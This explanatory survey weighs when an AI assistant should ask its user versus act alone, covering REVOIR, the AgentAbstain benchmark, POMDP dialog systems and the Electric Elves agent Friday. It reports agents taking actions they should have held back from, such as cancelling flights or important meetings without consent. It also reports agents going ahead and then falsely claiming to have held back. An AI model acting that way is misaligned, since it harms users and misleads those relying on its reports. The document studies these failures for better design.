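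REVOIR first has a language model list five things the user might mean. The model scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the program rescales the scores so they add up to 1. Scores of 8, 4, 4, 2 and 2 become probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The model then drafts an answer and rates how well it would serve the user under each interpretation. The expected utility of answering immediately is the average of these ratings, weighted by the probabilities.

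To estimate a question's value, REVOIR simulates how a user with each of the five intentions would reply, updates the probabilities after each reply, and has the model draft and rate a new answer. It does this for five candidate questions and keeps the best. If the user can correct a wrong answer, it also simulates the corrections and adds their expected benefit to the value of answering now. It sets the chance of a correction at 1 minus the probability of the most likely interpretation, which is 60% in the example.

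The asking cost depends on a word budget that the user sets for each message, such as 100 words to read and 50 to write. The cost is zero within the budget and rises linearly to 1 at twice the budget, so a 75-word reply would have a cost of 0.5. A word budget is easier for a user to state than a utility, but it doesn't count the interruption itself. Ten short questions have an asking cost of zero, although most people would probably find them worse than one long question.

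Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the method on 380 cases in which another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and also graded the answers from 0 to 1. The table shows results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, when the conversation ended with the agent's answer. ReAct is a common way of prompting a model to alternate between reasoning and acting, so the model decides for itself whether to ask:

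| Method | Questions per case | Quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low enough | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| Maximise information gain, smallest word budget | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| ReAct, best of 20 attempts | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| Model sees the correct answer and rewords it | 0 | 0.619 |

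REVOIR asked half as many questions as ordinary ReAct and nearly matched its answer quality. It also did better than information gain with about the same number of questions, so there was some benefit in asking about what would improve the answer instead of what would reduce uncertainty in general. ReAct with 20 attempts had the highest answer quality, but it processed over three times as much text as REVOIR with the largest budget.

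Whether REVOIR beats answering at once depends on how much a question bothers the user. With the smallest budget, it raised answer quality by 0.042 and asked 1.94 questions on average, a gain of about 0.022 per question. If a question reduces the user's utility by more than that, answering at once is better. In the calendar example, the penalty for asking is 0.1, more than four times as high. The two scales are not the same, but the comparison shows that even a slight annoyance can outweigh such a gain. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues calculated that REVOIR beat the other methods they compared when the penalty per question was above 0.008, so for this model its clearest advantage lies in a fairly narrow range, between 0.008 and about 0.022.

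REVOIR sensibly asked fewer questions when the model could be corrected. With the smallest budget, it asked 1.0 question per case instead of 1.9 and received 1.25 corrections. LookOut's rule would also ask less, because its upper threshold falls when a wrong action does less harm. The rule that asked until uncertainty was low enough went from 3.9 questions to 9.9, because it cannot take corrections into account. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that REVOIR also needed fewer clarifications overall, counting questions and corrections together. This holds for the larger word budgets, where the total fell from 5.6 to 3.9, but with the smallest budget it rose from 1.9 to 2.2.

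The choice between asking and answering mattered less for some larger models. When allowed to reason at least a little, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better by answering directly than with any of the interactive methods, because it covered several interpretations at once. For the question about Santa, it listed the actors in four versions of the story. The grading did not penalise long answers. This strategy resembles reciting the whole menu, as the bar staff did in the study by Tsvilodub and colleagues. It works only when a long answer is acceptable, and not when an assistant has to act on one interpretation, for example by booking a flight.

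REVOIR's largest gains came in simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone who hasn't stated preferences such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask useful questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat a rule of always asking by about six percentage points. Without the examples, it satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as always asking, but with an eleventh as many questions.

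The examples therefore explain the lead over always asking, and the calculation seems to explain the smaller number of questions. The agents did not work under quite the same conditions, because REVOIR asked all its questions before starting to cook, whereas the others could ask along the way. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues see this as a disadvantage for REVOIR. They took the results for the other methods from an earlier paper. They set the asking cost at 0.0005, so a question was worthwhile if it raised the share of satisfied preferences by just 0.05 percentage points.

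Because real users often ignore questions or give unhelpful replies, the researchers had the simulated user brush off 20% of questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still gave the best answers when the conversation ended with the agent's answer, even though its model of the user did not allow for such replies. When the user could correct the answer, REVOIR with Llama-3.1-8B did about as well as the method that maximised information gain, with about half as many questions. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, it gave the best answers and needed the fewest questions and corrections in total.

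People took part only as judges of the simulation. Nine members of a university read recorded conversations and said whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts agreed with the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases, but in only 8 of the 18 cases where the simulated user rejected an answer. In about half a dozen of the disputed cases, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users might miss such mistakes, which makes acting first and waiting for a correction riskier than it appears in the simulation. The volunteers also compared pairs of answers. They preferred one answer in 57 pairs, and their choice agreed with the automatic grades in 41 of them. That supports the grades in general but leaves considerable doubt about differences of one or two hundredths.

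### How often agents go ahead when they should stop

A better rule is most useful if agents currently make many bad decisions about when to act. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents decide badly, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments such as travel booking and file management. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and hold back from the other, and the two differ in a single respect, such as a missing detail, a contradictory instruction, a broken tool or a conflict between two records. Refusing and asking for clarification both count as holding back, so the results do not show how often the agents asked.

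Because the tasks are paired, an agent that always acts or always refuses gets only one task in each pair right and scores zero. An agent that chooses at random can expect to get at most 25% of pairs right. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but held back correctly in only 59.1% of the others.

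The failures differ in how much harm they would do:

| What the agent did when it should have held back | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Took no critical action but did not clearly refuse or ask | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead and then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

Agents therefore went ahead in about 22% of runs in which they should have stopped. In half of the task pairs, going ahead meant delivering a report or analysis that the evidence did not support. In the other half, it meant changing something. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which would have left a real traveller without a flight. Checking what the user wanted would have been more useful before the cancellation than after it.

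The agents were also not noticeably more careful when an action would change something, which is more worrying for a rule based on utilities. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved such actions and in 61.8% of those that called only for information. LookOut's upper threshold rises with the harm of a wrong action, so a program that followed it would hold back or ask more often in the riskier tasks. The comparison is imperfect, because changing a file can be harmless and a wrong report can do serious damage. But the models did not do especially well in the scenarios designed to have high stakes either. They got an average of 36% of pairs right in those scenarios, compared with 51% when a necessary detail was missing.

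In scenarios where the reason to stop emerged only during the task, the agent had already received the decisive information in 74% of failures but went ahead anyway. Calculating the value of a question would not help an agent that overlooks a warning it has received, because the calculation would start from the wrong probabilities. The calculation might help more with requests that are ambiguous from the start, where the models got an average of 39% of pairs right.

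The benchmark also shows why a single accuracy figure is a poor basis for choosing an agent. Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4% of pairs right, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it made different mistakes:

| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% |

Gemini correctly acts on 14 more of every 100 sound requests than Claude does, while Claude correctly holds back on about 14 more of every 100 flawed ones. A user would be better off with Gemini if flawed requests are rare and errors are easy to undo, and with Claude if flawed requests are common or errors do lasting harm.

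Liu and colleagues generated the tasks automatically, and three people who checked a sample of 100 pairs judged between 94 and 98 of them well designed. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance. Agents available in the first half of 2026 often failed to hold back in these tests, but the researchers did not test an agent that calculated expected utilities, so we don't know how many of those failures LookOut's rule would have prevented.

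## What changes when the assistant can ask more than once?

LookOut's rule treats a question as the last step before the program decides. But if the user mumbles the reply, or the reply settles only part of the matter, the program may need to ask again and combine the new answer with the earlier ones. It may also have to ask a question whose answer is useful only when combined with the answer to a later question.

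### Memory without a plan

Horvitz and Tim Paek, a psychologist at Stanford, built DeepListener to improve LookOut's spoken dialogs. Their paper *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* describes it as a way of making spoken commands more reliable by combining information from several utterances. After each utterance, the speech recogniser supplies a list of possible words, with a confidence score for each. DeepListener uses the list to update the probabilities of several possible intentions, including yes, no, hesitation ("hmm") and speech meant for someone else. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility at that turn.

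In one session, LookOut offered to help while people were talking in the background. DeepListener concluded that it was probably overhearing them, and its animated character displayed the thought "Was that meant for me?" The user then gave a muffled "yes", which the recogniser reported as "yes" with low confidence and "yeah" with medium confidence. Yes was now the most likely intention, but asking the user to repeat the answer still had the highest expected utility. When the user said "sure", LookOut went ahead with the scheduling.

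The calendar example can reproduce this sequence. Suppose the goal probability starts at 0.5 and the background talk does not change it. Suppose the recogniser is three times as likely to report the muffled "yes" when the user wants the calendar as when they don't, and five times as likely to report the "sure". The muffled "yes" raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75, which is below the upper threshold of 0.889, so the program asks again. The "sure" raises the odds to 15 to 1, a probability of 0.94, and the program acts. If it had discarded the muffled "yes", the odds would be 5 to 1, a probability of 0.83, and it would ask a third time.

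DeepListener carries its beliefs from turn to turn, but its policy is myopic, meaning that when it evaluates a question, it doesn't calculate what it might ask afterwards. Its designers gave each combination of intention and action a fixed utility, as LookOut has fixed utilities for asking. The utility of asking for a repeat therefore has to account for everything that might happen later in the conversation. With five kinds of response and seven actions, one version needed 35 such numbers, compared with six for LookOut. Horvitz and Paek set the probabilities in one version by hand, and when they described DeepListener, they had not yet compared it with a simpler speech system.

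Memory also helps a program stop repeating a strategy that isn't working. Paek and Horvitz built another prototype, Presenter, which moves through PowerPoint slides on spoken commands. In their example, the user keeps correcting Presenter's wrong actions. At first, its best option is to ask the user to confirm its guess. The recogniser gives the words a high confidence score, so asking the user to repeat them becomes less useful with each turn. After the third turn, the record of failures makes troubleshooting the best option, which can mean suggesting a remedy or ending the conversation. Presenter still chooses one step at a time, but its estimates now include how badly the conversation is going.

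Paek and Horvitz looked only one step ahead, for the best next piece of evidence, because calculating the exact value of a question requires considering every sequence of questions and answers that might follow. With ten yes-or-no questions available, there are 20 possible combinations of a first question and its answer, but nearly a million possible sequences of five questions and their answers. Paek and Horvitz cite 1968 work on medical diagnosis in which looking one step ahead was a reasonable approximation.

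### Two questions that are useless separately

The shortcut fails when answers are useful only in combination. Suppose Bob proposes lunch on Thursday if he and the user are in the same office that day. Each is equally likely to be in either of two offices, independently of the other. The user wants the calendar only if the offices match, so the goal probability is 0.5. Doing nothing is worth 0.65.

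The program could ask which office the user will be in. Whichever office the user names, Bob is equally likely to be there or not, so the goal probability remains 0.5. The question therefore has a value of zero, and asking it lowers expected utility by 0.1. Asking only about Bob's office has the same problem.

The two answers together resolve the uncertainty and raise the expected utility to 0.95, or 0.75 after subtracting 0.1 for each question. This beats doing nothing by 0.10, but a myopic policy asks neither question, even though it correctly calculates the value of each answer alone. If the user mentioned their own office, the same policy would ask about Bob's, because that answer would then be worth 0.3.

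Information gain doesn't help here if the program counts only information about the goal. The first answer removes no uncertainty about whether the user wants the calendar, so its information gain is zero bits. The program would have to count information about the offices as well, and then it might also count information about which restaurant Bob prefers.

A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by rewording the question. Asking "Will you and Bob be in the same office?" lowers utility by 0.1, but the answer gives the assistant all the facts it needs, so asking is worth 0.85. An assistant with a myopic policy would ask it. But not every set of relevant facts fits into one question that a person can easily answer.

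Fixed utilities can also hide the problem. If a designer gave the question about the user's office LookOut's usual utilities of 0.9 and 0.8, its expected utility would be 0.85 and the program would ask it. The program's probability estimate would still be 0.5 after the answer, so it would ask about Bob's office too, and then make the right choice. The utilities happen to work here, even though they are meant for a question whose answer settles the matter and the first answer doesn't. With the same utilities, the program would rate a question about the restaurant just as highly.

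### Planning over beliefs

A program can find the two-question plan by working backwards. After one answer, asking the second question is worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. Asking the first question leads to this position but subtracts another 0.1, so it is worth 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75, and the program should ask it.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, extends this calculation to longer conversations and unreliable answers. Its states include things the program cannot see, such as the user's goal. The designer specifies how the states can change, how likely each observation is in each state, and the reward for each action. After every reply, the program updates its belief, which is the probability it gives to each state. The value of a belief is:

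value of a belief = the highest, over all available actions, of [expected immediate reward + γ × expected value of the next belief]

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that determines how much later rewards count. In *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, a review of POMDPs in spoken dialog systems, Williams (2010) points out that choosing by immediate utility is like setting γ to 0. The program then doesn't need to plan, but its designer may need more trial and error to find immediate utilities that lead it towards the long-term goal. In the offices example, asking has an immediate reward of −0.1, so with γ at 0 a program would never ask unless the designer had already added the expected benefit to the question's utility.

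Even a planner can miss the two-question solution if γ is too low. With γ = 0.9, the plan is worth −0.1 − 0.09 + 0.77 = 0.58, which is less than the 0.65 from doing nothing. The planner asks the questions only if γ is above about 0.94. In a conversation that takes a few seconds, there is little reason to value an outcome less for coming two turns later, so a designer should probably keep γ close to 1.

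Williams, then at AT&T Labs, gives an example of a system committing to a wrong interpretation. A telephone travel system asked for a caller's name and misheard the answer as "Athens in Akron". It then asked whether the caller meant Athens, Georgia or Athens, Greece. When the caller said "neither", the system asked again. The caller gave in and said "Georgia", and the system began to plan a flight from Athens. A POMDP keeps several interpretations open, so it can drop a wrong one when later replies don't fit.

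A POMDP system can also use evidence that is too weak to act on alone. If the recogniser returns "Boston" twice with a confidence just below 0.40, a conventional system that rejects anything below 0.40 discards both replies, while a POMDP system combines them. It also considers what the user is likely to want. In one example, a voice dialler has already established that the caller wants someone called Jason. The recogniser then scores "Wilson" at 0.6 and "Williams" at 0.1, but callers are ten times as likely to want Jason Williams as Jason Wilson, so the system gives Jason Williams a probability of 62%.

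All this requires a detailed model. Even a toy system for booking trips between three cities had 1,944 states, one for each combination of six possible trips, nine records of what the user and system had already discussed, 18 things the user might say, and whether the conversation had just begun. Williams says that a few hundred recorded dialogs or fewer are generally enough to estimate the probabilities. The designer must also choose rewards, which are no easier to justify than LookOut's utilities.

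Computation was the harder problem. In a task with four details to fill in, such as the cities and the time, and 1,000 possible values for each, there are 10¹² possible goals. Updating the beliefs directly would take about 10⁴⁸ steps after each reply. Researchers found two main ways to reduce this computation. One treats details such as the departure city and the date as independent. The other groups goals together until a reply distinguishes them. For example, the voice dialler starts with everyone in one group and splits off the people named Jason when it recognises "Jason".

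Planning also needed a shortcut. A weather service that covers 1,000 cities could ask for the city, confirm any of 1,000 names or give any of 1,000 forecasts, which makes 2,001 actions. But only the most likely city is worth confirming or giving a forecast for, so the planner can choose from three actions, based mainly on that city's probability. According to Williams, these methods allowed systems to track beliefs in real time by 2010. They were approximations, and *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) still describes exact representation and optimisation as computationally intractable.

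The shortcut used for the weather service makes a POMDP more like LookOut, because both rely mainly on the probability of the best guess and choose among a few options. Unlike LookOut, the planner sets its cutoffs by estimating how whole conversations turn out. A designer could therefore do the planning in advance and give the assistant a simple table of thresholds.

### Does planning help more when speech recognition is poor?

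In Williams's simulations, the three-city travel system earned 10 points for the right ticket, lost 10 for the wrong one and lost 1 for each question. As recognition errors increased, every system scored lower, but the POMDP's lead over an ordinary MDP grew. The POMDP had a similar advantage over three hand-written strategies of the kind used in commercial systems.

The MDP also planned ahead and was trained with the same rewards, but it kept only one estimate of the user's goal and replaced it whenever new input arrived. The widening gap therefore measures the benefit of keeping several interpretations open, not the benefit of planning. DeepListener also kept several interpretations open.

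Williams cites experiments with people in which optimised policies completed more dialogs successfully than hand-written ones by making better use of the probabilities. But a hand-written policy doesn't necessarily maximise expected utility at each turn, so these experiments don't show whether planning further ahead does better than that. Bui, Poel and colleagues compared the two approaches in *A POMDP approach to Affective Dialogue Modeling*, using a simple route-navigation task where the system also observed the user's emotional state. Their POMDP strategy outperformed a greedy one, which looks only at the next step, as well as a random strategy and three hand-written ones. They call the results preliminary.

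A smaller version of the travel task lets us calculate the effect of planning exactly. Suppose there are only two destinations, Boston and Austin, equally likely at the start, and the rewards are the same as in Williams's simulation. Each time the system asks for the destination, it mishears the reply with a fixed probability, and the errors are independent.

A myopic system asks once and books the city it heard, because a second answer cannot improve its choice. If it hears "Boston" twice, it books Boston, as it would have done anyway. If it hears "Boston" and then "Austin", the two cities are equally likely again, so Boston is still as good a choice as Austin. This is another form of the two-offices problem, because the second answer is useful only if the system may go on to a third.

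A planner can continue until it has heard one city twice more often than the other. If a is the share of replies it hears correctly, each pair of questions settles the matter with probability a² + (1 − a)² and otherwise leaves it where it started. The plan therefore takes 2 / (a² + (1 − a)²) questions on average, and the system books the right city with probability a² / (a² + (1 − a)²). The table compares asking once with the best plan at each error rate:

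| Replies misheard | Points from asking once | Points from the best plan | Average questions in the best plan | Gain from planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.00 | 9.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 8.00 | 8.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 7.00 | 7.32 | 2.4 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 5.00 | 5.88 | 2.9 | 0.88 |
| 30% | 3.00 | 3.45 | 3.4 | 0.45 |
| 40% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

As the error rate rises, the gain from planning grows and then shrinks. Planning helps only when the system mishears between about 7% and 34% of replies. One answer is enough when it hears almost everything correctly, and at a 40% error rate, each extra answer adds too little information to justify losing a point.

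Many speech systems of the time were in that range. Williams puts the error rate at 20% to 30% for all but simple tasks. AT&T's deployed systems correctly recognised about 92% of replies to yes-or-no questions and about 78% of replies naming a city and state. At those rates, planning would gain about 0.09 points for the yes-or-no question and 0.88 for the city. The gain will be smaller if the recogniser tends to mishear a particular caller's "Boston" the same way every time, because repeated answers then add less.

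Recognition errors reduce the benefit of planning in the example of the two offices, so poor speech recognition is not in itself a reason to plan. The program reaches the right conclusion if it recognises both answers correctly or gets both wrong. If it recognises 95% of answers correctly, the plan beats doing nothing by only 0.03 instead of 0.10. Below about 93%, it is best to ask neither question, so the myopic policy is right. AT&T's yes-or-no recogniser would fall just below that threshold if all its errors were mistaking yes for no or no for yes.

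### One question at a time with language models

Recent language-model agents can ask about almost anything, but the methods that explicitly calculate a question's value still tend to look only one step ahead. Dong and colleagues' agent, in its guessing games, and REVOIR both do this. The animal game shows how much this could matter. With 100 animals and a penalty of 0.05 per question, an agent using an accurate one-step rule never asks and scores only 0.01 on average. An agent whose every question splits the remaining animals as evenly as possible identifies the animal after about 6.7 questions on average and scores 0.66. The one-step agent would ask only if the list had 20 animals or fewer.

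GPT-4.1, which overestimated the value of its early questions, scored about 0.17 per animal at that cost, still far below the ideal plan's score. Much of the remaining gap may come from poorly chosen questions and wrong beliefs about animals, which planning wouldn't correct. None of the rules Dong and colleagues compared involved explicitly planning several questions ahead, so their results can't show whether that would have helped.

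Training can also undervalue a question whose answer helps only in combination with the answer to a later one. In the two-office example, Li and colleagues' reward for informative replies would be zero for whichever question came first. A model could still learn to ask that first question if the training method also gave it credit for the success of the second. Li and colleagues did not test whether this helps.

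### The tenth question of the day

A planner that assigns the same cost to every question can still ask too many, because people may mind a third question more than the first. Paek and Horvitz allowed for this in the Bayesian Receptionist, a prototype that handled requests at Microsoft's front desks, such as calling a shuttle or giving directions. The prototype raised the cost of asking with each further question about the same request, "perhaps even exponentially" (*Uncertainty, Utility, and Misunderstanding*, 1999).

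Suppose the cost of asking in the calendar example doubles with each question, from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.4. After the muffled "yes", when the goal probability was 0.75, the program would still ask a second question, because the upper threshold at a cost of 0.2 is 0.778. It would never ask a third at a cost of 0.4, because no answer can be worth more than 0.36. The two questions about the offices would now cost 0.3 in total. This modest increase in annoyance would remove the plan's whole benefit, because asking both questions would be worth 0.65, the same as doing nothing.

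The kind of question also matters. Paek and Horvitz asked 104 people to imagine a receptionist who had not understood a request. They clearly preferred "I'm sorry, can you repeat that?" to "I'm sorry, I need more information," so the researchers suggested that a system might sometimes pretend to have misheard when it had failed to understand. That might annoy the user less, but it could waste a question, because a user who believes the system misheard will probably repeat the same words more clearly instead of explaining the request.

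The Receptionist counted questions about one request, while a calendar assistant serves the same person all day. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first question of the day lowers utility by 0.10, and that each question increases this reduction by 0.03 for every later one. The tenth question then lowers utility by 0.37, which is more than any answer could be worth. The user receives five messages in the morning, each with a goal probability of 0.2, and five in the afternoon, each with a probability of 0.5. An answer is worth 0.12 in the morning and 0.30 in the afternoon.

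A program that considers one message at a time asks about the first because the benefit, 0.12, is more than the cost, 0.10. It then leaves the other morning messages alone and asks about all five in the afternoon, at costs that rise from 0.13 to 0.25. Its total gain for the day is 0.57. Without the first question, the total would have been 0.70, because that question gained 0.02 in the morning but reduced the afternoon's gain by 0.15.

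The program can avoid this mistake without a POMDP by adding to each question's cost the harm it does to later questions. If five more questions are expected that day, this adds 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 and raises the cost of the first morning question from 0.10 to 0.25. The program then asks nothing until the afternoon, when each question is still worth asking at a total cost of 0.22. LookOut's thresholds remain usable with the higher cost, but a designer would need to know how quickly irritation builds up and whether it fades after an hour or overnight. The Receptionist's rising cost was a design choice, and Paek and Horvitz were still collecting users' ratings to determine how steeply it should rise.

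## How does planning a sequence of transfers of control work?

When an assistant asks its user whether to postpone a meeting, other people may be waiting for the answer. The assistant can wait for the user, decide alone, or wait for a while and then decide. Handing the decision to the user or taking it back is called a transfer of control. In 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute tried transfers of control on their own meetings with a system called Electric Elves.

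### Friday and the missing researchers

*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes a system of the same name that gave each researcher a software agent called Friday. Friday tracked its user through their calendar, computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and GPS outside it. If the user seemed unlikely to reach a meeting in time, Friday messaged their phone or Palm handheld to ask whether to cancel the meeting, delay it or let the others start without them. It then passed the answer to the other participants. The agents also chose speakers for research meetings by auction and faxed lunch orders to nearby restaurants.

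In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, first published in 2002, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) write that Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would attend a meeting on time. Friday often lacked reliable information about where its user was or what they intended to do. The user could supply it, but disliked interruptions and might not answer. A wrong or late decision wasted the time of everyone invited.

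The first version of Friday, a prototype described in *DON’T CANCEL MY BARCELONA TRIP* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000), learned from its user's choices. It used two decision trees, which are branching series of tests that end in a prediction. The tests covered such things as the user's location, the meeting time and the number of people attending. One tree predicted what the user would want done, and the other whether the user would want Friday to ask first. To collect examples, Friday displayed its proposed action in a dialog box, where the user could correct it and tick whether Friday should ask in similar situations.

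Five people tried the prototype for two weeks, and the paper gives results for two of them. For one user, the first tree stopped making mistakes after ten meetings, and this user let Friday make every decision. The other user chose a different remedy almost every time. The tree kept making mistakes, and this user didn't let Friday decide anything.

Neither tree dealt with a user who failed to answer. When the second tree called for a question, Friday asked it and waited indefinitely, while the other participants gathered in the meeting room and wasted their time. The researchers then added a limit. If the user had not replied within five minutes, Friday did whatever the first tree predicted. This worked better at first, but when the agents began running around the clock, four serious failures followed:

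| What Friday did | Explanation given by the researchers |
|---|---|
| Cancelled Tambe's meeting with the director of his division | The tree had generalised too broadly from its examples |
| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting | The five minutes ran out, and Friday had to choose |
| Delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | Friday applied a learned rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to the other participants |
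| Volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give | The tree had generalised too broadly, and Friday followed it when the time ran out |

The delays in the third case add up to about four hours. The second and fourth cases show a flaw in the time limit itself. Friday asked a question only when the second tree predicted that the user would not want it to decide alone, but the time limit let Friday decide alone in exactly those cases.

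### Was the one-shot decision to blame?

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe criticize earlier methods for "rigid one-shot transfers of control", in which an agent commits itself either to deciding alone or to handing the decision over and waiting for an answer. The first choice fails if the agent decides badly, and the second fails if the person doesn't respond. They also object that earlier methods ignore the harm that errors and delays do to the rest of a team.

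In their introduction, they raise both objections to a range of earlier work. The first method they describe transfers control when that has a higher expected utility than an autonomous decision, and they cite the 1999 work on email alerts by Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel as its source. Other methods they list transfer control when the agent is very uncertain, when a mistake could do serious harm or when the agent lacks the ability to decide.

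But the versions of Friday that failed followed decision trees learned from past choices instead of comparing expected utilities, and those trees contained no figure for how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that wrongly cancelling a meeting with a director does 20 times as much harm as rightly cancelling it does good. Under LookOut's formula for the action threshold, the agent should then cancel without asking only if it is more than 95% sure that cancelling is right. Scerri and colleagues themselves say that Friday needed to consider the potential harm of risky decisions explicitly to avoid that failure. An agent that made LookOut's single comparison with reasonable utilities would have considered it.

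The version with the time limit was not strictly one-shot either, because it gave control to the user and then took it back. Its weakness was that the limit was always five minutes, after which it always followed the tree, regardless of the meeting's importance or the user's location.

The criticism also applies only partly to Horvitz's systems. The alerting program does not ask anyone to make a decision, and its calculation already includes loss from delay, though only the recipient's. LookOut gave the user control for a limited time and then decided to do nothing, although Scerri and colleagues say that it does not address the possibility of a late or missing answer. It did not calculate how long other people could wait, but no one else was waiting.

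The failures are therefore good evidence that an agent should consider the harm from mistakes and should not apply one time limit to everything. They do not test the expected-utility rule that the introduction criticises.

### The expected utility of asking for a while

Scerri and colleagues propose that the agent choose a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of transfers, with time limits, that continues until someone decides. They write H for giving control to the human, A for a decision by the agent, and D for changing the arrangements with the rest of the team to allow more time for the decision. In H(5)A, the agent asks the user and makes the decision itself if no answer comes within five minutes. In HDA, the agent asks, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, and decides if there is still no answer.

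Comparing strategies requires four pieces of information. The first is decision quality, the average utility of the decisions a person or agent would make. It falls as mistakes become more likely or more serious. In the calendar example, at a goal probability of 0.6, the program's decision quality is 0.6 and a truthful user's is 0.96, before subtracting anything for asking the question.

Response probability is the probability that someone has answered by a given time after being asked. Friday's users took about five minutes on average to answer a dialog box on their workstation, an hour to answer a message on a Palm, and two days to say whether they wanted to give a presentation. LookOut's fixed utilities for asking don't account for these differences unless the designer changes them for each way of reaching the user.

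The wait cost is the loss that builds up until a decision is made. It usually rises with time, as more people arrive at the meeting room and find that nobody knows what is happening. At some point it stops rising, for example when everyone has given up and left.

Finally, a time-buying action reduces the wait cost but causes some disruption. If Friday delays a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, the team is back where it was 15 minutes earlier, when a missing decision did little harm. But the delay inconveniences everyone who has to change their plans.

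The simplest strategy that does more than LookOut's single comparison is to ask and then act after T minutes without a reply. Its expected utility has one part for the case where the user answers in time and one for the case where they don't:

eu(ask, then act after T) = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) × [Q_user(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [Q_agent(T) − W(T)]

Here f(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q is decision quality and W(t) is the wait cost up to that time. The integral adds up the results for each reply time before T, weighted by how likely it is. The last term covers users who have not replied by T, in which case the agent decides after the team has waited T minutes.

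Suppose, with invented figures, that the user's decision quality is 1 and the agent's is 0.6. Reply times follow an exponential distribution with an average of five minutes, which means that a user who has not yet answered is equally likely to do so in any coming minute. The wait cost is 0.01t², with t in minutes, so it is 0.01 after one minute, 0.25 after five and 1 after ten. The formula then simplifies to:

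eu = 0.5 + (0.1 + 0.1T) × e^(−T/5)

| Time limit | Chance that the user decides | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes (act at once) | 0% | 0.60 |
| 2 minutes | 33% | 0.70 |
| 4 minutes | 55% | 0.72 |
| 5 minutes | 63% | 0.72 |
| 10 minutes | 86% | 0.65 |
| 20 minutes | 98% | 0.54 |
| None (wait indefinitely) | 100% | 0.50 |

Waiting indefinitely always leads to the better decision but has the lowest expected utility. If every reply took exactly five minutes, waiting would have an expected utility of 0.75, higher than acting at once. But the penalty for waiting grows with the square of the time, so the 14% of replies that take more than ten minutes account for about two thirds of the average penalty. A time limit removes those long waits and keeps most of the benefit of the quick replies.

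The best limit is four minutes, where the expected utility is 0.725, slightly more than at five. It follows from a comparison like the one Achloptas and Horvitz derived for holding back an alert. The agent should keep waiting as long as

chance of a reply per minute × (user's quality − agent's quality) > rise in the wait cost per minute

The left side is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and stays the same. The right side is 0.02t, which reaches 0.08 after four minutes.

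A time limit that is nearly ideal in one situation can be harmful in another. If the user is away from the office and takes an hour to answer on average, asking and waiting up to five minutes before acting is worth 0.40, while acting at once is worth 0.60. The best limit in this case is 20 seconds, which gains almost nothing over acting at once. The agent would do better to ask well before the meeting, when waiting does no harm, although users may not know so early whether they will be on time.

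Now suppose the user is back at the workstation, but the agent's decision quality is −5 because it might cancel something important. A five-minute limit gives an expected utility of −1.34, while waiting indefinitely still gives 0.50. This is roughly what happened to the weekly research meeting. Scerri and colleagues conclude from their own model that a five-minute limit works well when the agent decides about as well as the user, and very badly when the user's decisions are ten times as good.

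The exponential distribution does not account for how long the user has already been silent. The researchers consider it a reasonable approximation for people who move around during the day, since they may become available at any moment. But five minutes without an answer makes it more likely that the user has left the desk. If there were an even chance from the start that the user had gone and would not answer, the best limit in the example would be about 1.7 minutes instead of four. An agent that can detect its user's location has less to guess, but it must change its strategy when the user moves.

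### From a strategy to a policy

The deployed version of Friday therefore kept choosing actions as the situation changed, instead of committing to one strategy before the meeting. Chalupsky and colleagues call this "an ongoing process rather than a single decision". Friday used a Markov decision process (MDP), which works like the POMDPs used in spoken dialog except that the agent can observe the current state. The solution is a policy, a rule that gives the best action for every state. When the user answered, walked into the building or failed to appear, the state changed and Friday looked up the action for the new one.

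For a meeting, the state records who has control, any answer from the user, the user's location, the meeting's original time, how long remains until its currently scheduled time, and whether it is still on. Friday cannot observe whether the user intends to come, so it uses location instead. Someone who is outside the department just before the meeting starts will probably be late. The model of each meeting had about 2,800 states, mostly because it divided time into very small steps.

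In each state, Friday could ask the user, wait, delay the meeting by various amounts, cancel it, or announce that the user would or would not attend. Transition probabilities described how likely the user was to reply or move from the office to the meeting room during any interval. The longer the average reply time, the less likely a reply was in the next few minutes.

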